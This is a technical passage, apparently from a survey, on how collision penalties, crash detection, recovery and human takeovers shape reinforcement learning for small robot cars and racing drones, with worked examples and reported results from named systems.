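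*CORAL* also changes its reward during training, but it shrinks the crash penalty relative to the reward for arriving. The penalty stays at 60 while the arrival reward rises from 75 on the shortest routes to between 1,040 and 1,560 on the longest. The penalty therefore falls from 80 per cent of the arrival reward at the start of training to 4 to 6 per cent at the end. Success fell to 55 per cent when Saleem and Kim removed both the changing reward weights and the gradual increase in difficulty. This result supports making the task harder in stages, but not raising the crash penalty.

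They also trained an adapted version of CuRLA, an earlier system that adds a collision penalty partway through training. It reached the goal in only 10 per cent of episodes on the longest routes. But it used a camera instead of a laser scanner, and its reward did not depend on the planned route, so the timing of the penalty may not have affected the result. A direct test would be to train two groups of cars, one with the full penalty from the start and one with a penalty that gradually rises to the same level, and compare their crashes and the distance they cover.

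### A common unit for harm and progress

The indifference points so far don't account for how serious a crash is. When the penalty depends on impact speed, the accepted crash rate does too. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at speed v, and Knox and colleagues' figure of 1.02 km per crash assumes an impact at about 1.35 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, with everything else the same, the indifference point would be about 45 km per crash.

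Some designers set the penalty by who or what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist. It also subtracts 15 for leaving the road and adds 25 for arriving. Penalizing a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist more than one with a vehicle is reasonable, but the amounts are hard to defend as a measure of harm, because the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same as for leaving the road and smaller than the reward for completing one trip.

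These numbers have no unit, so nobody can check them against anything outside the reward function. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring reward in money, as the expected change in net profit for everyone affected, including people outside the car. Governments already price small changes in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce such risks. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million.

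Suppose that out of 1,000 crashes, 990 cause 5,000 dollars of damage each, nine cause injuries worth 100,000 dollars each, and one kills somebody. With the 2020 value, the average cost is 17,450 dollars, and the death accounts for two-thirds of it. If each kilometre of driving is worth 1 dollar, the indifference point is one crash per 17,450 km. Pricing harm can therefore produce a penalty thousands of times larger than the reward for a kilometre, as in this invented example.

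A designer could use 17,450 as a fixed penalty and get the right average, but the car would have no incentive to slow down before a crash it can't avoid, or to hit a fence instead of a cyclist. Setting the penalty for each crash to its estimated cost would create both incentives, but the program would have to predict injuries from what it can measure.

Expressing the penalty in money doesn't settle how strict the standard should be either. If a kilometre of progress is worth 1 dollar and only deaths count, a penalty of 11.6 million dollars per death accepts one death per 11.6 million km. If a kilometre is worth 10 cents, the same penalty accepts one per 116 million km. The value of progress matters as much as the price of harm, and it can be harder to work out. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes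 the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would rather use the second. Breaking the law is also hard to price, because the consequences include fines, lost time and sometimes prison. If the reward already includes repair costs, a collision penalty that covers damage to the car counts that damage twice.

Designers can also choose the exchange rate between progress and crashes after training. Some multi-objective methods learn a set of policies suited to different weights, and the designer then picks one. This makes it easier to adjust when fuel prices change, for example, but someone still has to decide how much progress a crash is worth.

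For a small research car, time may be a more practical unit than money. If a crash takes two minutes of repairs and resetting, and a minute of full-speed driving is worth a minute of the researchers' time, the penalty should equal the reward for two minutes of driving. For the example car, this gives C = 1,200 and an indifference point of one crash per 360 metres. If repairs and resetting took an hour, C would be 36,000 and the indifference point would be one crash per 10.8 km.

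## How does a physical crash differ from a simulated one?

If a small research car needs two minutes of repairs and resetting after each crash, a hundred crashes take more than three hours. A simulator restores a clean start in one step, so a hundred simulated crashes cost almost nothing. The two events differ at every stage:

| Stage | In a simulator | On hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The program finds that two shapes touch or overlap | The impact moves, wears or breaks the machine and whatever it hits |
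| Detection | The program reads the exact positions and sets a flag | Sensors have to pick out the impact and may miss it |
| Afterwards | The program puts the vehicle back at a starting position | The vehicle stays where it hit until a person or a recovery policy moves it |
| Next run | The vehicle is as good as new | Parts may be bent, loose or missing |

The damage depends largely on speed. For the example car, hitting a wall at 3 metres per second is about as violent as falling 46 centimetres, which a sturdy small car can survive many times. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that reached 28 metres per second. A crash at that speed is comparable to a fall from 40 metres, and a full-size car travelling that fast could kill someone.

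A crash can change a machine even if nothing breaks. The drone's camera sat on a flexible plastic mount, and impacts shifted the camera's angle. A two-degree error makes a gate five metres away appear about 17 centimetres from its true position. So after a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of its safer policies and calculated the new camera angle from the recorded images.

Some teams test with simulated obstacles before risking a collision with real ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a real drone first flew using depth images that a simulator generated for its position, so a mistake near an obstacle could not damage the onboard computer. The drone later flew all three real tracks with a reported success rate of 100 per cent, but its laps took 16 to 23 per cent longer than in the earlier tests.

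### The hidden collision penalty

Honda and colleagues trained their small car on indoor tracks with walls made of flexible hoses, and after most crashes it was driving again within a few seconds. A learning target that counts no reward after a crash therefore makes crashes look worse than they are. The researchers call this error a hidden collision penalty because it is not part of the reward function.

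To calculate it, let V be the value of driving on from the state after recovery, and let n be the number of steps that recovery takes. If the car could recover instantly, it would keep all of V. A real recovery delays this value by n steps, so the car keeps γⁿV and loses

(1 − γⁿ)V.

Under termination, the learner counts a loss of V. The hidden penalty is the difference between the two losses:

V − (1 − γⁿ)V = γⁿV.

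With γ = 0.99 and V = 100, and leaving out the penalty C and any steps before impact, the losses are:

| Recovery time | Loss from the delay | Loss under termination | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| 400 steps | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| The car never recovers | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the crash is k steps away, every number in the table is multiplied by γᵏ. The hidden penalty is largest for robots that recover quickly, so the conventional target is least accurate for them. Treating the crash as terminal is correct when it destroys the robot. If one crash in ten destroyed the car and the others took 40 steps to recover from, the average loss would be about 40.

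For this learner, a long repair reduces future value almost as much as destruction does. At the 20 steps a second used by Honda and colleagues, a one-minute repair lasts 1,200 steps, and discounting leaves less than 0.001% of the future value. The learner therefore cannot learn from recovery time alone that replacing a car is worse than spending a minute fixing it, so the explicit penalty has to reflect the difference.

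The hidden penalty can be much larger than the explicit one the designer chose. This car earns a reward of 0.3 per step at its speed limit of 3 metres per second, and a crash at that speed subtracts 3, which is what the car earns in half a second of driving. In a simulated copy of the track, states far from a collision were worth about 26, and recovery took 38 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the hidden penalty was therefore about 0.99³⁸ × 26, or 18, six times the largest explicit penalty.

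### A learning target that includes recovery

Honda and colleagues' method, ReBound, treats the action that causes a crash and the recovery that follows as one long step. Its target is

y = r + γⁿ⁺¹ max Q(after recovery).

Here r includes the crash penalty, and the estimate of future value comes from the first state in which the learned policy is back in control. This is called semi-Markov bootstrapping because the steps can have different lengths. In normal driving, n is 0 and the formula is the usual Q-learning target.

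Recovery steps earn zero reward. The car's reward is its forward speed, so reversing away from a wall would otherwise penalize the driving policy for an action it did not choose. The recovery policy is a fixed controller that plans one second ahead and drives at no more than 1 metre per second. It returns control after 30 steps without a collision, so every recovery lasts at least 1.5 seconds.

Suppose the example car can recover from a crash in 40 steps and then drive on with a value of 100. With C = 10, the three ways of treating the crash give these values:

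| Treatment of the crash | Target for hitting the wall | Value of driving on at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | −10 | −7.8 |
| ReBound | 56 | 57 |
| Time-out | 89 | 89 |

In the last row, the learner uses the value after recovery but counts the whole recovery as a single step. Braking and turning round is worth about 82, less than hitting the wall, so this learner would choose to crash. With ReBound, braking is still worth more than crashing, but by 25 instead of 90.

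If the car could recover in seven steps or fewer, crashing would be a quicker way to turn round than braking, and ReBound would favour it too. A larger C would fix this. With the hidden penalty gone, the designer has to include any harm beyond lost time in the explicit penalty.

ReBound also uses reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at every step. Without centering, all the values would become large once crashes no longer end the sum of rewards, and the differences between good and bad actions would be small by comparison. For a long transition, the learner subtracts the estimate for each of the steps, with the usual discounting. This lowers every value by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

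### What ReBound achieved

In simulation, Honda and colleagues trained five cars with each method on each of three courses and tested every car from ten starting positions. A test ended at the first collision or after 25 seconds, so recovering from a collision could not improve ReBound's result. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended in a collision.

| Training method | Copy of the lab track | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
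|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 70 | 87 | 73 |
| Time-out | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovery-aware target only | 50 | 97 | 93 |
| Termination with reward centering | 23 | 73 | 63 |
| ReBound (recovery-aware target and centering) | 3 | 30 | 33 |

ReBound removed a large penalty for crashing, and its cars crashed less. According to the researchers, termination makes the target drop almost to zero just before a collision, and a neural network tends to smooth out such a sharp drop, so its estimates are wrong close to the walls, where a fast car most needs accurate ones. With ReBound, the target drops by only about a third. On the same recorded driving, ReBound's estimates followed their target more closely than the other network's did.

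The recovery-aware target removed the hidden penalty, but without centering, cars trained with it crashed more often on the two larger courses than cars trained with termination. Centering without the new target reduced crashes on all three courses, but on the lab track the car averaged only 0.59 metres per second. The full method also earned the highest returns in the table, so it did not avoid crashes by driving slowly.

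Honda and colleagues also changed the recorded recovery times and retrained small networks to measure how much of the later value they kept. After a 30-step recovery, the network should have kept 74 per cent and kept 80. After 640 steps, it should have kept about 0.2 per cent but kept 31. The researchers take the downward trend as confirmation of their theory. The direction is correct, but a network with errors this large would badly underestimate how much a slow recovery reduces later value.

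The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. The results above use TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. With SAC, ReBound improved the average return on two courses but lowered it from 257 to 187 on Oschersleben. On that course, SAC with ordinary termination did better than any method in the table.

The researchers trained one car with each method for up to 900 episodes on a real, very slippery lab track about 13 metres round. A person was needed only to place the car on the track and change its batteries. In 25-second tests that ended at the first crash, the ReBound car averaged a return of 73, compared with 2 for the car trained with termination. Driving at the speed limit throughout would give a return of 150. The ReBound car was also faster, at 2.0 metres per second compared with 1.2.

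This is a large difference, but each method had only one training run on the real car. Results for the termination method varied widely in simulation, so its one run on the real car may have been unlucky. Even after more training on a 40-metre course, the ReBound car averaged only 20.5 metres per test, about half a lap. ReBound assumes that every crash is recoverable, and the researchers leave irrecoverable failures to future work.

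### FastRLAP: crash, reverse, try again

*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, used automatic recovery to train a car of the same scale from camera images. The car practised alone on indoor and outdoor courses. When it crashed or got stuck, a short script picked a random steering angle and reversed the car a short distance. The learned policy could only drive forward, so it needed the script to back away from a wall.

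A person first drove one slow lap, which set the checkpoints and gave the learner some early examples. The part of the network that processes images had already been trained on recordings from a different robot. During practice, the car chose commands ten times a second, while a nearby workstation updated the policy over a wireless link.

The reward at each step is the car's speed toward the next checkpoint, in metres per second. If the car's sideways acceleration exceeds a threshold, the program registers a collision and subtracts 0.2 times the acceleration. A jolt of 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, would subtract 4 points, slightly more than the car earns in one step at its indoor top speed. The car loses 10 points if it gets stuck, defined as moving less than half a metre in three seconds. At top speed, it could have earned about 100 points in that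 time.

These penalties are small, but the car could not avoid them by stopping, because its commanded speed never fell below 0.5 metres per second. Setting a minimum speed is another way to prevent the freezing problem, but it would be dangerous on a vehicle that sometimes needs to stop for people.

Training typically took less than 20 minutes, although some courses took 30 or more. The human expert in the table watched the car from outside, which gave a better view than the car's own camera.

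| Indoor course | Slow first lap | Best learned lap | Human expert | Crashes in training | Crashes per lap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 70 m | 54 s | 32.7 s | 25 s | 82 | 0 |
| B, about 120 m | 70 s | 44.2 s | 43 s | 135 | 3 |
| C, two hairpin bends | 17 s | 10.9 s | 7 s | 126 | 0 |

The last column is the median over the final five laps. On course B, the car's best lap was close to the expert's, but it still hit something about three times on a typical lap. It could survive these collisions because it was small and its indoor speed was capped at 3.5 metres per second. Crashes also affected its sensors, so the team pointed the indoor tracking camera at the ceiling to make collisions disturb the position estimate less.

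In simulation, the reversing script seemed to save time. The robot completed its first lap after about 174 seconds with the script and 405 seconds without it, and had 48 collisions in total with the script and 156 without it. These figures appear to come from one run each. Stachowicz and colleagues point out that their system has no explicit way to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. They expect that larger vehicles would need one because they can seriously damage themselves.

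### What carries over from a simulator?

Most researchers avoid real crashes during training by letting the policy crash in a simulator and then running it on the real vehicle without further learning. No program subtracts points when the real vehicle collides. The crash penalty affects that vehicle only through the behavior the policy learned in simulation, which suits the simulated vehicle.

A delay in the real car can cause a crash that does not happen in simulation. If a real version of the example car responds one step later than the simulated one, a command to brake at 90 centimetres from a wall takes effect at 60, too late to stop. Raising the crash penalty C in the simulator would not help, because braking at 90 centimetres always prevents a crash there.

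The designer can instead add the delay to the simulated car in some training episodes. Braking one step earlier loses very little reward, so with C = 10 and crashes ending the episode, it is the better choice if the delay occurs in more than about one approach in 490. With no penalty, the threshold is about one in 430. In this example, including the delay in training matters far more than the size of the penalty.

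Varying the simulator's settings in this way is called domain randomisation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) randomises delays, thrust and drag for a small drone that has to avoid moving obstacles. The paper's standard learner received penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin or being about to enter it, and a separate penalty for colliding. Raising these penalties made training unstable, although according to the paper, more careful tuning might have made the drone safer.

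Delay also causes errors in position. At 28 metres per second, a drone flies 48 centimetres in the 17 milliseconds that Bahnam and colleagues assumed a camera image takes to arrive. In their simulation, correcting for the delays reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. The edge of a racing gate is 75 centimetres from its centre, so an error of 29 centimetres uses up much of the available space even if the policy makes no mistakes.

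With the same braking force, a vehicle that is 10 per cent heavier needs 10 per cent more distance to stop. Bahnam and colleagues' drone model describes thrust and drag per unit of mass, so varying these values also covers drones of different weights. The researchers varied these values by 40 or 50 per cent in either direction for most policies.

Designers also add penalties for behaviour that works only in simulation. Sivashangaran and colleagues included their steering penalty because the simulator lets the wheels jump from one extreme to the other in a single step. A policy that exploits this makes a real car weave from side to side. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) penalises fast rotation because aggressive manoeuvres transfer poorly to a real drone. Such manoeuvres are likely to cause real crashes, but a crash penalty can't discourage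 them if they are harmless in the simulator.

### Does it matter what happens after contact?

Simulators are poor at predicting how objects move after a collision. Calculating the motion exactly requires finding forces that keep the objects from overlapping and also obey the laws of friction, which is slow and can be numerically unstable. Common simulators therefore use approximations, such as letting the objects sink slightly into each other and then pushing them apart. Others simplify friction in a way that can give it the wrong direction.

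*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured and partly corrected these errors for a robot arm that pushes blocks by striking them. The team first trained a small neural network on 100,000 simulated collisions. They then used ten real collisions to estimate the objects' friction and bounciness, and adjusted the network slightly to reduce the remaining error. The table shows how often the predicted motion was within 10 per cent of the real motion.

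| Block | Tuned simulator (MuJoCo) | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cylinder | 64% | 76% |
| Square | 50% | 55% |
| Triangle | 49% | 54% |

The correction improved policies for pushing the half-cylinder along a route by striking it repeatedly. Over three routes, policies trained with the corrected collisions succeeded in 18 of 30 real attempts, compared with 7 of 30 for those trained in the ordinary simulator.

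This study covers manipulation, where the robot is meant to make contact with objects. In collision avoidance, the error often doesn't matter, because the episode ends at contact and the learner never uses the simulator's prediction of what follows. It would matter if the penalty depended on the damage, or if the learner counted the value after recovery. A simulated car that bounces off a wall could recover in a second, while the real car might get stuck in a corner. The ReBound target would then include the wrong recovery time.

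Contact can also matter at the start of a run. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a racing drone takes off from a podium, but its simulator doesn't calculate the forces between the drone and the ground. To compensate, *SkyDreamer* changes the definition of a crash so that flying fast near the ground while steeply tilted can count as a collision. The drone therefore learns to climb before it accelerates.

### Swift and MonoRace

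Two racing drones show which crashes remain after this kind of training. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions. In simulation, its reward included progress toward the next gate and a bonus for keeping that gate in view. Swift lost 5 points and the episode ended if it hit a gate, fell below ground level or left a fixed area.

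The first policy trained for 50 minutes in simulation. The team then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and recorded how its position estimates and motion differed from the simulator's. They added these errors to the simulator and continued training, so realistic sensor errors could now make the policy crash in simulation. In simulated tests with realistic errors, a learned policy trained only with perfect sensing and simplified physics could not complete a lap.

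The racing drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against human pilots. It lost four races after hitting a gate, four after colliding with the opponent, and two because it was slower. The gate collisions happened despite the crash penalty. The penalty had never covered collisions with opponents, because the drone had no information about the other racer. Swift also took the same risks when it was far ahead, while human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

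A human pilot can crash at full speed and continue if the drone still flies. Swift could not count on doing the same, because Kaufmann and colleagues trained it in a simulator that ended every episode at a crash, so the policy never practised recovering.

MonoRace, developed by a separate team at Delft University of Technology, beat three human champions in a 2025 tournament with a single camera and no external tracking system. All six of its policies trained with a crash penalty of 10, but their times to complete the course ranged from about 16 to about 23 seconds. The slower policies were generally more reliable. They also trained with smaller gates, which would teach a drone to stay further from the edges of a real gate. The designers thus obtained different levels of caution without changing the crash penalty.

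In simulation, each policy completed about 90 per cent of its runs. The policy that won the main time trial completed five of its seven real flights. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but Bahnam and colleagues found simulated crash rates less useful for predicting real crashes, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's position estimate.

In both failures, hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 times gravity, and the resulting false readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. The policy had trained as if this estimate were always correct, so it could not learn from the penalty to avoid turns that overloaded the sensor. The team addressed the problem outside the policy, by replacing suspect readings with predictions from a model of the drone. All three later flights with this policy succeeded, but three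 flights are too few to establish a crash rate.

Other crashes would have happened even with a larger penalty for hitting gates. Electrical interference corrupted the camera images on many flights. Two of ten recorded flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and the other after 75 per cent of the images were corrupted. In a race with four drones, MonoRace flew into a slower one because it could not detect other drones.

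Designers of similar drones disagree on whether to penalise crashes. *SkyDreamer* dropped its penalty for hitting gates because it hindered learning and brought no benefit beyond that of ending the episode. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* gives a crash a weight of 4, equal to the weight for passing four gates in one version of the reward and one gate in another.

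Simulated failures can still be informative when the simulator reproduces what makes the real task difficult. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a drone in three real obstacle courses, and it reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17 flights. Both failures in the densest course happened in cluttered pockets between obstacles, the same kind of place where the policy had failed in simulation.

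## How does a real robot know that it has crashed?

A real robot has to infer a crash from its sensor readings, usually with a simple rule such as a limit on acceleration. The learner has no other record of crashes, so a false alarm affects training in the same way as a real collision, and a missed crash in the same way as ordinary driving. If the alarm also ends the episode, one wrong reading causes two errors in the learning target.

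| Signal | What it can miss | What it can mistake for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Bump switch | Contact away from the switch or too light to press it | A jolt that closes the switch |
| Acceleration spike | Slow bumps and scrapes | Hard cornering, rough ground, a mechanical fault |
| Motor current | Glancing blows, wheels spinning against a wall | A slope, thick carpet, hard acceleration |
| Failure to move when commanded | Any impact the robot bounces away from | Tall grass, a weak battery |
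| Range reading below a threshold | Glass, objects above or below the scan | A safe pass through a narrow gap |
| Human label or takeover | Contact that the person doesn't notice | A manoeuvre that only looked dangerous |

### What the sensors pick up

A bump switch is the most direct of these signals. Gregory Kahn and colleagues used limit switches in experiments with real crashes in 2017. Covering a whole robot with switches is difficult, though, and most drones already carry an accelerometer.

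*Air Bumper* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the accelerometer on a caged 1.45-kilogram drone to detect collisions. The program registers a possible collision when the acceleration along any axis passes a threshold, after allowing for gravity on the vertical axis. One impact usually produces several consecutive abnormal readings, so the program takes the largest reading in a short window and counts a single collision. A program that assigns penalties needs a similar step, because otherwise it could apply the penalty C several times for one impact.

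In the main test, the drone flew between two points with a transparent panel in its way. Its laser scanner's beams passed through the panel, so its map showed free space there. The drone hit the panel in all ten flights, and the accelerometer rule detected all ten collisions. A range threshold would probably have missed them all. In one flight, the drone received a command to back away about 0.18 seconds after the impact.

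Ten detections out of ten is a good result, but a detector that misses one crash in four would still detect all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the rule raised an alarm in flights without a collision. Fast, aggressive flight could produce large accelerations, and so can a fault. *On-board Deep-learning-based Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Cause Detection and Identification* (Sadhu, Zonouz and Pompili, 2020) shows recordings from a drone whose propeller broke in steady flight. The accelerometer readings swung widely because the drone had lost thrust on one side.

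The right sensor can depend on the terrain. *BADGR* (2020), a navigation system for a ground robot, labels a collision in urban areas when the laser scanner detects a nearby obstacle. Off-road, where a scanner may also register grass that the robot can drive through, it labels a collision when acceleration and rotation suddenly drop. It uses high rotation speeds to label bumpy ground separately, so a rough path doesn't have to count as a crash.

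Motor current rises when a robot pushes against something, but some of the motor's torque goes into overcoming friction in its gears, which is hard to model. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) avoids this problem on a legged robot by measuring the torque at the output of each joint. In its hardware tests, the error in the estimated contact force stayed below 0.2 newtons. This precision is harder to get from a car on a slippery floor, because its wheels may spin when it is against a wall.

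These methods can be very fast. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) compares two of them on a robot with several linked arms. A method based on accelerometers took 3, 6 and 17 milliseconds to detect collisions with three different parts of the robot, while a method that infers contact from the robot's momentum took at least 6, 10 and 24. The difference matters for stopping a robot before it injures someone, but not for labelling the example car's crashes, because each of the car's steps lasts 100 milliseconds.

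Wheel spin also affects detectors that check whether the robot is moving. If the program measures movement from the wheels, a car stuck against a wall can appear to be driving at full speed. Stachowicz and colleagues therefore measured their car's movement indoors with a tracking camera.

A range threshold has the opposite problem from an acceleration threshold, because it can record a crash when nothing has touched. *Depth-CUPRL* (de Jesus, Kich and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated drone 47 cm wide. If the drone comes within 62 cm of an obstacle, the program subtracts 1 from the reward and ends the episode. The drone would therefore "crash" in any gap narrower than 1.24 metres, even if it flew through the middle. An ordinary step earns 0.01, so each penalty cancels the reward from 100 steps of flying, and the drone also loses any reward it would have earned later in the episode. The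 program is penalising proximity, so a collision rate measured this way isn't comparable with a count of contacts.

### How detection errors change the reward

If a detector catches a share q of all crashes and each detected crash carries a penalty C, the expected penalty per crash is qC. With C = 100 and q = 0.8, the average penalty is 80. The designer could restore the intended average of 100 by raising C to 125, provided the detector misses all kinds of crash equally often.

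A missed crash can do more harm if it also hides the end of an episode. Suppose C = 10, and after a missed crash somebody lifts the example car back onto the open track while the program keeps recording. The data then show a car that drove at a wall and was on a clear track one step later. The target for this step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the detector misses one crash in ten and detected crashes end the episode, the average target for hitting the wall is

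0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100 = 1.

This is higher than the value of staying parked, so in a dead end the car would choose to crash. The program can avoid this error by marking every manual reset in the data, whether or not the detector raised an alarm.

False alarms make driving look worse. With C = 100, a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of steps costs 0.1 per step on average, a tenth of the reward for full speed. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every 100 seconds. The value of driving at full speed without ever crashing falls from 100 to 90. If each alarm also ends the episode, it falls to

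(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 82.

With a crash penalty of C, one false alarm every C steps cancels the whole reward for driving at full speed. That is one false alarm every ten seconds when C = 100, and one an hour when C = 36,000, the penalty for a crash that takes an hour to repair. A larger penalty therefore requires a more reliable detector, or the car may learn to stay parked even if it can drive safely.

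This assumes that a parked car sets off no false alarms. If false alarms were equally frequent whatever the car did, and didn't end the episode, they would act like a constant subtracted from every reward and leave the best policy unchanged. Errors change what the car learns when they depend on its behaviour.

### Learning to avoid the detector

Suppose the example car's program records a crash whenever horizontal acceleration exceeds 8 metres per second squared. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r. If it hits a soft wall head-on at the same speed and stops over a distance d, its average acceleration is v²/(2d). The table uses d = 5 cm.

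| What the car does | Acceleration (m/s²) | Contact? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a bend of 1 m radius at 3 m/s | 9.0 | No | Yes |
| Takes the same bend at 2.5 m/s | 6.3 | No | No |
| Hits the wall at 3 m/s | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Hits the wall at 0.8 m/s | 6.4 | Yes | No |
| Scrapes along a straight wall at a steady 1 m/s | Near 0 | Yes | No |

The detector catches the violent crash, but it also penalises the fast, clean bend and lets the car lean on walls without a penalty. An agent that maximises this reward would slow down in bends and might use a wall to help it turn, as long as it hit the wall at less than about 0.9 metres per second. Raising C would make the agent more careful to stay below that threshold but would not discourage gentle contact.

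If the same detector also measured the crash rate, that rate could fall to zero during training while the car touched the walls more and more often. The penalty in *FastRLAP* also depends on an acceleration threshold, so fast cornering could in principle trigger it.

Combining two sensors can either catch more crashes or reduce false alarms. Suppose each sensor catches 90 per cent of crashes and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of steps, and their errors are independent. If either sensor is enough to record a crash, the program catches 99 per cent of crashes but has nearly twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. If both must agree, it catches only 81 per cent, with one false alarm in a million steps, or about one every 28 hours at ten steps a second. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. A kerb can jolt the accelerometer and press the bump switch at the same moment, and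 a slow scrape along the car's side may set off neither.

### When the label comes late

If a detector reports a real crash late, the program can attach the penalty to the wrong action. Suppose the example car bounces off a wall and the alarm comes two steps later. The car may already be turning away, in which case the program records the penalty for that turn. The learner can still pass some of the penalty back to the impact through its value estimates, but it also lowers the value of turning away from a wall the car hasn't hit.

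Waiting for more evidence lengthens this delay. Honda and colleagues' program needs three occupied readings in a row, which reduces false alarms from single bad readings. Stachowicz and colleagues' program needs three seconds to recognise a stuck car, so the label can arrive 30 decisions after the action that caused the problem.

If the learner uses a replay buffer, the program can correct the timing of the penalty before training. It holds back the last few seconds of data, and when an alarm comes, it moves the penalty to the step when the impact began, which it must estimate accurately.

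Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FPV-CRASH*, tested how well a program can find this moment in video from a drone's own camera. They collected 1,052 clips from online compilations, half of them showing a crash, and marked the main impact in each crash clip. Their model looks at ten frames spread across a complete clip and returns one time. On 105 crash clips that it hadn't trained on, it did better than a rule that always guesses a point about 80 per cent of the way through the clip:

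| Method | Mean error | Median error | Within 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 1.12 s | 0.66 s | 37.1% |
| Model | 0.56 s | 0.33 s | 65.7% |

The fixed guess does fairly well because editors of these compilations tend to cut soon after the crash. When Zhang and colleagues held out whole compilations for testing, the model's mean error rose to 0.72 seconds. People don't always agree on the moment of the crash either. When a second person also marked 53 of the clips, the two times were within half a second of each other in 85.7 per cent of cases.

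At ten decisions a second, the model's median error would be about three steps, which is too large to identify the action that caused a crash. The model also works only offline, because it needs the whole video, including what happens after the impact. It could help a researcher find crashes in recordings but couldn't trigger a drone's recovery.

Two other choices limit its use for reward. The dataset marks the impact after which the pilot never regained control and leaves out earlier light contacts, although one of them may have caused the crash. The researchers also measured timing only on clips that contain a crash, so their results include no false-alarm rate. A program would first need another method to decide whether a flight included a crash.

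### Takeovers as crash labels

Companies that test autonomous vehicles often have a person ready to take control. Each takeover, or disengagement, provides a label with no extra collection work, usually before any damage occurs. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a sidewalk robot on this signal alone.

A person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. A contact sensor would not detect that the robot had entered the street or a driveway. In six hours, the robot covered 17.4 km and the person intervened 1,926 times, or about once every nine metres.

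Kahn and colleagues trained a network to predict, from a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, the probability of a takeover at each step. The robot chose the plan with the lowest sum of these probabilities. In training, they treated every step after a takeover as another takeover, so a plan that fails early gets a higher total than one that fails late. In an eight-step plan, a takeover predicted with certainty at the second step adds 7 to the total, while one at the last step adds 1.

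On 2.3 km of new sidewalks, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers. A network that imitated the recorded driving averaged 13.4 metres. A third method, which used reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise, averaged 2.0 metres. The results show that takeovers contain enough information to learn from. They don't show that a penalty is a poor way to use takeovers, because the group had to rebuild the third method without its original code and trained it on data partly collected by other policies.

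Human takeovers also don't show how often the robot would have crashed, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person hadn't stepped in. If one takeover in four prevents a crash, a penalty of 25 per takeover matches a crash penalty of C = 100 on average. But the robot still loses 25 when a safe manoeuvre makes the person nervous enough to take over, and a more cautious person would teach it to drive differently.

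On public roads, many takeovers have little to do with collisions. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities for *Improving While Deployed*. In the raw logs, 35.8 per cent concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, 33.5 per cent concerned lane changes, and only 22.3 per cent concerned obstacle avoidance. Some of the other takeovers may also have involved a risk of collision, but a program that penalised every takeover as a crash would often be penalising something other than a collision risk.

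*DRARL* (2025) first searches the recording for other road users whose movements could explain the takeover. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as "casual" and discards it. This removes some false alarms but could also remove a takeover that prevented the car from hitting a kerb or a wall.

Drivers also tend to react after the car has made its mistake. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the car's path as undesirable if a takeover follows within six seconds. To work out what the car should have done, they shift the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and add variations of the car's own plans. A turn made two seconds earlier may take the car off the road, so a separate network scores all these paths. One of them replaces the recorded path in the training data only if it scores clearly higher.

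A driving model trained on these corrected examples succeeded in 81.6 per cent of test scenarios in computer reconstructions of real scenes, compared with 75.3 per cent for one that imitated the drivers directly and 70.9 per cent for the original model. The method doesn't use a crash penalty, but a designer who turns takeovers into penalties faces the same problems of unnecessary and late interventions.

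### Penalising the emergency brake

An automatic brake can provide a similar signal without a person. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) trained a small indoor robot in a real office. A person drove the robot, sometimes trying to crash it on purpose, and a learned policy corrected the person's commands when the robot was heading for an obstacle. If a crash seemed imminent, the robot braked as hard as it could.

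The brake triggers when the robot would hit something within

0.1 + v/(2a) seconds

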